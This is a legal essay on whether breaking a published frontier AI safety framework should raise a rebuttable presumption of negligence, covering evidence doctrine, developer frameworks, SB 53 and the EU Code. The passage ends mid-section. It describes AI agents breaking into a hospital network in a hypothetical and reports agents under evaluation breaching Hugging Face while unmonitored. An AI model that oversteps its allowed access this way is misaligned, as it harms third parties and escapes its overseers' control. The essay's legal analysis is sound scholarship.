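# Should Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Codes Trigger Rebuttable Presumptions of Negligence?

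## How a negligence claim is proved and what a presumption changes

Under a proposed rule of evidence, a rebuttable presumption of negligence, a court would treat an AI developer as careless if a victim proves that the developer failed to do something its published safety code promised and that harm followed, unless the developer shows otherwise. The rule would apply to the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the limit of current capability. A safety code is any published document that sets out how such companies will test, guard and release their models. Some developers write their own code (a company framework), and some sign one that covers several companies. The rule would operate within negligence law, which lets people claim compensation from those whose carelessness has injured them. In the United States, this is mostly state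 law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures can amend.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for cyberattack ability before release. With a competitor about to launch, the developer skips the test and releases its model. A customer uses the model to build an agent (a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) and gives it a routine job. While doing that job, the agent breaks into a hospital's network, corrupts patient records and wipes the software that runs the scanners. The hospital sues the developer.

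Part of this has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, which is close to the hospital's grievance. The legal basis is different, though. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and asks for court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and the surrender of profits. A victim that wants compensation for its own losses has to bring a separate claim. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that a developer that breaks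 its own framework already risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, a Californian statute on frontier AI, but that fine would not pay to repair the hospital's network.

### What the hospital has to prove

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists the elements of a negligence claim as duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury.

The question of duty is whether the developer owed the hospital any care. The two never dealt with each other, but that rarely matters. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone whom a company's activities foreseeably endanger. Choi thinks, though, that some courts might find no duty towards distant victims whom a developer could not have foreseen at the time of release. If a criminal had directed the agent,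 the hospital would also face the case law on third-party misuse, which differs between states, most visibly on gun manufacturers.

The proposed rule concerns breach, the failure to take reasonable care. The standard is objective, so a jury considers what a reasonably prudent developer would have done in the same position, regardless of what the defendant believed or intended. A developer can therefore break a promise in its safety framework without being careless. The framework may have promised more testing than ordinary prudence requires, or the developer may have replaced the promised test with a better one. The presumption would require a court to presume breach from the broken promise without further proof.

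To prove factual cause, the hospital must show that the break-in would not have happened if the developer had run the test. Proximate cause, which many lawyers now call scope of liability, excludes liability for harm that is too remote or too unforeseeable. The hospital is in a good position here because cyberattack tests are meant to anticipate network intrusions. Choi adds that the precise manner of injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen the injury's general nature, and doubts that a developer could escape liability by arguing that the model's own unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation.

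Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage. If the developer had skipped the test but nothing had gone wrong, nobody could sue in negligence, just as a driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but owes no compensation. Courts also often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost profit that does not arise from physical injury or damage to property. The hospital would argue that its disabled scanners were property damage and that the cancelled appointments resulted from it. Its claim would be much weaker if the agent had only diverted its customers. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should relax this limit where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

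The hospital must prove every element on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This means each element must be more than 50 per cent likely to be true. The hospital bears two separate burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for a reasonable jury to find it true. If the judge decides that a claimant has not met this burden, the claimant loses without the jury deliberating. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and the party who bears it loses if the jury cannot make up its mind.

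To meet the burden of production on breach, the hospital would normally call an expert to testify that a careful developer would have run a cyberattack test before releasing a model like this one. If the hospital has no expert or other evidence of breach, the judge stops the case. If both sides call experts and the jurors find them equally convincing, the hospital loses because it has met the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion.

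### Five weights for a departure

The law could give proof that the developer skipped the promised test any of five degrees of force on the question of breach. The table assumes that the hospital has already proved every element except breach. If the developer offers evidence, its safety chief testifies that two other evaluations covered the same ground.

| Weight of the departure | Neither side adds anything on breach | The developer adds evidence of care |
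|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence: the jury may hear about it | Open. The judge may stop the case if the skipped test alone could not satisfy a reasonable jury; otherwise the jury decides | The jury weighs everything, and the hospital loses a tie |
| Permissive inference: the jury may find breach from it alone | The jury decides, and may lawfully go either way | The jury weighs everything, and the hospital loses a tie |
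| Shifted burden of production: the developer must answer it | The hospital wins | The jury weighs everything, and the hospital loses a tie |
| Shifted burden of persuasion: the developer must disprove breach | The hospital wins | The jury weighs everything, and the developer loses a tie |
| Conclusive proof: the departure is a breach | The hospital wins | The hospital wins, and the evidence of care is irrelevant |

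A permissive inference differs from a presumption because the jury is free to reject the inference. Broadfoot (1993) explains in *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* that anyone may infer one fact from another, and that a presumption is an inference the law makes binding until someone rebuts it. A permissive inference still helps the hospital because it guarantees that a jury will hear the case.

Ramakrishnan's main proposal for breach would have the same value without depending on safety codes. When a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safe performance, Ramakrishnan would let the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach. Breaking into a hospital's network plainly qualifies, so the hospital would reach the jury whether or not the developer had published a framework. A presumption based on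 the code is therefore worth adopting only if it offers more than access to a jury.

At the other extreme, conclusive proof is hardly a rule of evidence. The North Dakota Courts' published commentary on that state's rule describes so-called conclusive presumptions as statements of substantive law. If a departure always amounted to a breach, the code would become the legal standard of care, and a developer that skipped a test for an excellent reason could not use that reason as a defense. The proposed rule avoids this because it is rebuttable. Whether it shifts the burden of persuasion or only the burden of production depends on its wording and, if the drafters write only "presumption", on the law of the court that applies it.

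A presumption can also favour the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a rebuttable presumption that participating developers took reasonable care, as a weaker alternative to a full safe harbour against claims over user misuse. In an ordinary negligence case, this presumption would change very little unless it raised the standard of proof the hospital must meet, because the hospital already carries both burdens on breach. A presumption against the developer, by contrast, moves a burden from the hospital to the developer.

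### How long a presumption lasts

American evidence scholars have argued for more than a century over what happens to a presumption once the opponent offers evidence against it. James Thayer, a Harvard law professor, held in 1898 that it vanishes. On this view, a presumption only requires the opponent to produce evidence, so it ends once the opponent does. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. A Missouri court in 1906 compared presumptions to bats, "flitting in the twilight, but disappearing in the sunshine of actual facts". Broadfoot illustrates the theory with a man missing for seven years, whom the law presumes dead. If the opponent shows that the man announced on leaving that he would stay away for ten years, the presumption drops out. The jury then weighs the long absence against his statement, without any special instruction from the judge.

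Edmund Morgan, the theory's most persistent critic, objected that it lets worthless evidence destroy a presumption. In the Rhode Island case of *McIver v. Schwartz*, for example, a car owned by the defendant and driven by the defendant's employee damaged the plaintiff's property. From the ownership and employment, the law presumed that the employee was driving with permission and on the employer's business. Only the defendant testified otherwise, and neither the judge nor the jury believed the testimony. The defendant nevertheless argued, following Thayer, that the testimony had eliminated the presumption, that the plaintiff had no other evidence, and that the judge should therefore not have let the jury decide. Under the same theory, the safety chief's account of two other evaluations would eliminate the presumption against the hospital even if no juror believed it.

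Morgan traced presumptions to four kinds of reason: procedural convenience, one party's better access to the evidence, the probability that the presumed fact is true, and social policy. Morgan thought judges should ideally give each presumption an effect that matched the reasons for it, but concluded that no judge could do this in the middle of a trial. As a practical remedy, Morgan urged shifting both burdens to the party opposing the presumption.

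Superior access to evidence is the reason for a presumption that most obviously fits AI developers. Broadfoot gives the example of a person suing a railway, which holds its own policies, practices and most of the physical evidence. A presumption of negligence protects the person who lacks this information and gives the railway a motive to investigate itself. The same argument applies almost unchanged to a developer that holds its own test logs. Probability is a harder reason to apply, because it depends on how often developers that depart from their codes have in fact been careless.

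The committee notes printed with the *Rules of Evidence* record a disagreement over Rule 301 before Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. The advisory committee that drafted the rule followed Morgan and would have required the opponent to disprove the presumed fact. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise that left the burden of persuasion where it was but let the jury treat the presumption as evidence even after it was contradicted. The Senate thought this would confuse juries, quoting the judges' own committees, who held that "Presumptions are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence", and its version became law. Under Rule 301, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion remains with the party who had it originally.

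This follows Thayer's theory, with a concession to the other side. According to the report on the final text, once the opponent has produced contrary evidence, the judge may no longer tell the jury that it may presume the fact, but may still tell it that it may infer the fact from what the claimant has proved. In that case, a hospital suing under such a rule would lose the benefit of the shifted burden of production, but the jury could still draw the permissive inference.

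Even in a federal court, Rule 301 would not normally govern the hospital's claim. Under Rule 302, state law determines the effect of a presumption wherever it supplies the rule of decision, and the committee notes explain that this covers presumptions about an element of the claim, such as breach. State rules vary. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* shifts only the burden of production. To meet that burden, the opponent must offer evidence that would permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. Otherwise, the court must treat the fact as proved. North Dakota follows Morgan and shifts the burden of persuasion, on the ground that the social considerations behind presumptions deserve the stronger effect. Arizona's drafters considered the federal rule in 1977 and declined to adopt any rule.

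California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, uses both theories. Its Evidence Code, reproduced in Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009), sorts rebuttable presumptions by purpose. A presumption that serves no public policy beyond helping to decide the case at hand shifts the burden of production. Under section 604, which follows Thayer, the jury must assume the presumed fact until the opponent introduces evidence that would support a finding against it. The jury then decides on the evidence "without regard to the presumption". A presumption that implements a wider public policy shifts the burden of proof, and section 606 requires the opponent to prove that the presumed fact is untrue. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604* and Counsel Stack's *California § 606* confirm that both provisions remain in force with the same wording.

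The reason a legislature gives for the proposed rule could decide which burden of proof it shifts. If the only justification is that developers hold the evidence, a California court would have good grounds to treat the rule as a way to bring out that evidence, and to shift only the burden of production. If the purpose is to make developers keep their safety promises, the rule implements a public policy and shifts the burden of persuasion. California already has a presumption of negligence that rests on policy alone. An employer that fails to secure workers' compensation cover is presumed to have negligently caused an employee's injury, although missing insurance is not evidence of how safely the employer ran the workplace. A legislature that cared which burden shifted would specify it in the statute, because section 602 turns the common phrase "prima facie evidence" into a rebuttable presumption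 without fixing which burden it shifts.

The Constitution once looked like an obstacle to the stronger version. In *Mobile, J. & K.C.R. Co. v. Turnipseed* (1910), the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that made injury by a running train prima facie evidence of the railway's negligence, and stressed that the railway only had to produce some evidence in reply. In *Western & Atlantic R. Co. v. Henderson* (1929), it struck down a Georgia statute that made the railway prove its own care, partly because a collision at a crossing has no rational connection with anyone's negligence. The drafters of Rule 301 thought the doubt was gone by 1959, when the Court in *Dick v. New York Life Ins. Co.* applied a state rule that made an insurer prove suicide. A presumption based on a code departure would probably have passed even the older test, because the hospital has to start from something the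 developer did or failed to do about safety, while the Georgia statute required only an accident.

### What the shift changes in practice

In theory, shifting the burden of persuasion changes very few verdicts. Let *p* be the probability, in the jury's view after hearing all the evidence, that the developer was careless. If the hospital bears the burden, it wins when *p* is above 0.5. If the developer bears it, the hospital wins when *p* is at least 0.5, because the developer must show that the probability of care, 1 − *p*, is above 0.5. The verdict therefore differs only when *p* is exactly 0.5. It differs in more cases if the law also demands stronger proof from the developer. If a legislature required clear and convincing evidence of care, and jurors took that to mean a probability of at least 0.75, the hospital would win whenever *p* exceeded 0.25.

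Real jurors do not think in exact probabilities, and "we can't tell" surely covers more than a single point on the scale. The larger weakness of the calculation is that it treats *p* as given, when *p* depends on what the jurors have heard. In the hospital's case they may have heard very little, because the reasons for skipping the test, the results of any substitute and the warnings that staff raised are all in the developer's files. Without a presumption, the missing evidence counts against the hospital, which has to look for other evidence outside the company. A presumption would require the developer to open its files or lose. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the safety choices are made inside a few developers' laboratories. It uses this to argue for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the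 harm even if it had taken every care. A presumption is a milder response to the same complaint, since a careful developer can still win.

Filling the gap in the evidence from outside the company is expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital has lost $3 million and has a 40 per cent chance of winning at trial, so the claim is worth $1.2 million before costs. Proving breach costs $1 million, because lawyers must read internal documents and experts must reconstruct the missing evaluation, and the rest of the case costs $500,000. The hospital would spend $1.5 million to pursue $1.2 million, and a sensible lawyer would advise against it. If a presumption cuts the cost of proving breach to $200,000, the whole case costs $700,000 and is worth bringing, even though the chance of winning is still 40 per cent and no juror finds the evidence evenly balanced.

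Part of what the hospital saves becomes a cost to the developer, which now has to document its care in cases where it did nothing wrong, and may settle a weak claim because defending it costs more. This matters less when the developer can show its reasons cheaply. A company that wrote down why it skipped the test, and what it did instead, needs little more than the memo and a witness.

Much of a presumption's effect would come before trial. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a complaint before the parties exchange documents, to grant summary judgment afterward, or to end the case when the claimant has finished presenting evidence. According to the congressional report on Rule 301, a presumption alone is enough for the claimant to defeat the last of these requests. At the first stage, the hospital could plead breach by pointing to the promise and the skipped test, without inside knowledge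 of what a prudent laboratory does. It would still have to learn that the developer skipped the test, which is easy if the developer publishes its results for each release and may be impossible otherwise.

The choice between Thayer and Morgan matters most at summary judgment. If only the burden of production has shifted, the presumption lapses once the developer files a statement from its safety chief. The hospital then needs either evidence of its own or a judge who thinks the skipped test is enough evidence by itself. If the burden of persuasion has shifted, the developer has to convince the judge that no reasonable jury could doubt its account, and a judge will seldom accept that on the word of the company's own employees. The hospital then keeps its case, which gives the developer a reason to offer a settlement. Since the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as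 van der Merwe and colleagues point out, this bargaining position may be worth more to the hospital than the verdict.

### The causation gap

Even with a presumption of breach, the hospital must still prove causation, which in this example may well be harder to prove than breach. The careless act was an omission, so the hospital has to show what would have happened if the developer had taken care. The test would have had to reveal that the model could break into networks, the developer would have had to respond by delaying the release or adding a safeguard, and the safeguard would have had to stop this particular agent. If the jury puts the probabilities of these steps at 80, 80 and 70 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps happened, the probability of all three is about 45 per cent. The hospital therefore loses, even though each step is more likely than not.

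An expert can test some of this by running the skipped test on the released version of the model, if the developer has kept it. A clean result would almost certainly defeat the claim, however reckless the decision to skip the test, because the developer would have released the model anyway. An alarming result would settle the first step, but the hospital would still have to argue about how the developer would have reacted. The framework may help again here if it commits the company to a specific response. Some victims will not get even this far. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a person whose bank login was stolen with the help of an AI system may never find out that AI was involved.

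Legislatures have begun to deal with causation separately. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. The hospital's developer therefore cannot blame the agent, but it can still argue that the test would have made no difference. To relieve the hospital of the burden of answering that argument, a legislature would have to enact a presumption of causation alongside the presumption of breach. European Union law uses a presumption of causation in some product liability claims.

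## The safety codes developers publish and what counts as departing from one

The hospital can rely on a broken promise only if the developer made one. Developers make such promises in their own frameworks and in codes that governments and experts draft. Since January 2026, California law has also required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### Company frameworks

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven other developers with similar frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most frameworks share a basic design. The company names a few capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models against the thresholds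 and describes the safeguards it will add once a model crosses one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model at the Critical threshold can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The hospital's $3 million loss is far below that scale, although the skipped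 test and the break-in belong to a category of risk that the framework tracks.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) with access to sensitive assets, but not cyberattacks. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to watch and promised only "either pre- or post-deployment testing". A hospital suing Anthropic for skipping a cyberattack test before release would therefore find no clear promise of one in either version. It would have to look in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the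 company assesses and mitigates cyber offence. The hospital would find a clearer promise from OpenAI, which commits to testing cybersecurity before deployment.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around what it calls Critical Capability Levels. It announced a third version in September 2025, with more detail on how it assesses risk (Google DeepMind, 2025), and added another set of thresholds in some domains in April 2026.

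### Codes that several developers share

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. No regulator enforces these commitments. The companies also set their own thresholds, so a company that relaxes its framework relaxes much of what it promised in Seoul.

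The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, is looser still. It is a general guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it has no signatories. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may nonetheless carry weight in negligence cases as a picture of reasonable practice. That is an argument about custom, though, and a company can depart from the framework only if it has committed itself to following it.

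The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by a regulator, the European Commission, which published it in July 2025 to help companies meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. The chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, assess serious risks before they put a model on the market, and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

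The Act binds every provider that places such a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how a provider shows that it has complied. A signatory can rely on the Code until the EU adopts formal technical standards, whereas Meta must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a departure from the Code is only evidence of an offence.

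The Code was still in use in autumn 2026, and signatories still needed help interpreting it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a legal analysis of the Code's eighth commitment. That commitment requires signatories to decide who in the company is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give those people adequate resources.

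### How far the codes are still voluntary

California made company safety frameworks a legal duty with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first such law in the country. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. As enacted, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a short transparency report with each new model.

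The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response and the risks of internal use. It rarely dictates how a developer must handle them. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a developer with a modest approach can comply by describing and following it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check.

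The fine for breaking a framework depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The statute also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Whether a violation also proves breach in the hospital's own claim depends on the doctrine of negligence per se.

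New York and Illinois have followed California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, enforced by the state's attorney general. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, groups Illinois's S.B. 315 with these two laws and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It describes them as showing an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI.

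OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers best known for their safety frameworks, have each responded to these laws by producing a second document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses statutory requirements in its compliance framework. California can clearly fine a developer for breaking the compliance document. Fining one for breaking the voluntary document would be harder, although a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk is unlawful wherever it appears. A presumption limited to the framework SB 53 requires would therefore probably miss the document with the more ambitious promises. The proposed rule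 would reach both documents because it covers any published code.

### Promises, judgments and aspirations

A published commitment may still be too vague to break. The clauses below come from the current frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI and from the EU Code.

| Kind | Source | Commitment | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable promise | Anthropic | Publish a report on the risks of its models "every 3-6 months" | Whether the report appeared in time |
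| Testable promise | OpenAI | Test covered models for dangerous capabilities "before we deploy our models" | Whether the tests took place before release |
| Testable promise | European Commission | Allocate four risk responsibilities inside the company | Whether the company allocated them |
| Discretionary judgment | OpenAI | Hold back a model with High capability until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Whether OpenAI made that judgment by its own procedure |
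| Discretionary judgment | Anthropic | Delay development "as needed" if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to a highly capable model | Whether Anthropic believed it had such a lead, and what it then thought necessary |
| Aspiration | Anthropic | "Work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | Nothing definite, since there is no deadline or measure |
| Aspiration | European Commission | Promote "a healthy risk culture" | Nothing definite |

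The promises that are easiest to test are mostly about paperwork and timing, while those that matter most for safety, about whether a model is safe enough to release, leave the decision to the developer's discretion. This is understandable, because nobody can specify years in advance what will make a future model safe. Anthropic gives this as a reason for moving away from fixed lists of controls, and now asks how a developer could argue that its systems are safe.

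A discretionary clause often comes with a procedure that a court can check. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. If the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. A developer that skipped this approval would have departed from its code, even if its decision was sensible. If it followed the procedure but judged badly, there would be no departure, and the hospital would have to prove breach in the ordinary way.

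Even a clause that looks firm can turn out to be discretionary. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. By August 18, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward), put its largest training run on hold, and decided to rewrite the framework. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and set out the stronger safeguards this required.

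Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on its internal records and on how a court reads the clause. The duty to halt may have begun on August 7, or only when the company was satisfied that the model had crossed the threshold. It ended once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided what was adequate. It is also unclear whether pausing part of the training counts as halting development. A claimant's lawyer would argue that the clause is a promise a court can test. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that it left the decision to the company's judgment, and I suspect many judges would find that reading easier to defend.

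A clause's trigger can cause as much trouble as the clause itself. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. If a developer wrongly rates a model below the threshold, its framework does not require the safeguards, so omitting them is not a departure. The error may still be careless, but the hospital would have to prove that without the presumption.

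### How developers have changed their promises

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The most important revision took effect on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops this commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by state-level attackers, for instance, changed from a commitment to an industry-wide recommendation.

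Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because the company kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports.

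The revision changed which omissions a court could treat as departures from Anthropic's code. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, the revision removed both the threshold and the duty. Failing to write an affirmative case for a model that crossed the threshold would therefore have been a departure in January but not in March.

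Other revisions have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July it stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. OpenAI's April 2025 revision mostly loosened its code. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk but now allowed the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards.

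### What counts as a departure

A developer departs from a safety code when it fails to do something specific that it undertook to do in a code it wrote or signed. To prove a departure, the hospital would have to identify a code that was in force when the developer acted and a clause definite enough to check. It would then have to show that the clause's conditions had been met and that the developer did not do what it had promised. It would not have to show carelessness. The developer's reasons do not matter until it tries to rebut the presumption, when they become the central issue.

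If, the day before it releases a model, a developer deletes its promise to test for cyberattack ability, there is no departure on this definition, provided the new version was public at the time and the old one had not already required the test by an earlier date. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, but SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. Without a further rule, a company could change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public weeks later. The sensible solution is to hold the developer to the last version it had published.

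Some late revisions have respectable reasons. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. A legislature that distrusts such timing could bind developers to the version in force when final testing began, but that would also hold them to clauses they had good reason to drop. Under either rule, the hospital could still show the jury the timing of the change as ordinary evidence.

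Some codes let the developer loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI's 2025 framework does so, and Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had a comparable footnote, which applied if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A developer that relies on such a clause departs from its code only if it ignores the attached conditions. OpenAI, for example, promises to confirm that the risk landscape has changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so it would break that promise if it quietly matched a rival. Since the developer knows why it invoked the exception, a court could reasonably expect it to produce evidence that the exception applied.

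Substitution is harder to judge because it depends on the code's wording. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse or to replace them with "equally or more robust measures", so swapping one safeguard for another is a departure only if the new one is weaker. To prove that, the hospital needs an expert and the developer's internal results. If a developer instead promises a particular test and allows no substitute, running a different test is a departure even if the new test is better. The hospital then need only show that the promised test did not happen, and the developer must justify its choice. Developers that expect to change their methods therefore have a good reason to write "or equivalent" into every clause.

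Anthropic disclosed a trivial lapse in its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also changed a set of test tasks without amending the policy, run certain tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one group of tests around the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

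The three-day delay is a departure because Anthropic missed a specific deadline. It would be absurd to presume negligence on that basis if a model caused harm a year later. A rule could avoid this by requiring the departure to be material, meaning serious enough to affect safety, or by requiring the harm to be of the kind the clause was meant to prevent. Under the second condition, the hospital could still rely on a skipped cyberattack test but not on a late report about biological weapons. That condition would not exclude a cyberattack test that ran three days late, so the rule probably needs both. Anthropic volunteered that it had missed the deadline, and a company might be slower to do this if the disclosure could be used to raise a presumption against it.

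A developer that never wrote or signed a code cannot depart from one. Because Meta refused to sign the EU Code, a claimant could not use that code to raise the presumption against it, but could still use Meta's own framework. A frontier developer below SB 53's revenue threshold need not have a framework at all. If such a developer had adopted no code and its untested agent broke into the hospital, the presumption would not apply, and the hospital would have to prove carelessness without it.

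## Negligence per se: when breaking a law proves a lack of care

American courts already let a victim prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law, a doctrine called negligence per se. If a statute had ordered the hospital's developer to test every model for cyberattack ability, the hospital could in most states prove breach by showing that the developer skipped the test, without needing an expert to explain what a careful laboratory does. The proposed presumption would give safety codes some of the same force, although no legislature wrote them.

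### The elements, the excuses and the limits

The standard formulation is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts need not follow it but often do. Under section 14, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to protect against the type of accident the violation caused, and the victim belongs to the class of people it meant to protect.

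Negligence per se covers only the type of accident the broken law was meant to prevent, and the classic illustration is *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874. A shipowner ignored a law that required separate pens for animals carried at sea, and a storm washed a cargo of sheep overboard. The owner of the sheep could not rely on the broken law, because its purpose was to stop disease from spreading, and the sheep had drowned. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a legally required test for biological weapons would not be negligent per se if its agent broke into a hospital. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) argues from such cases that if courts used the doctrine to punish lawbreakers, the legislature's reason for passing the law would not matter.

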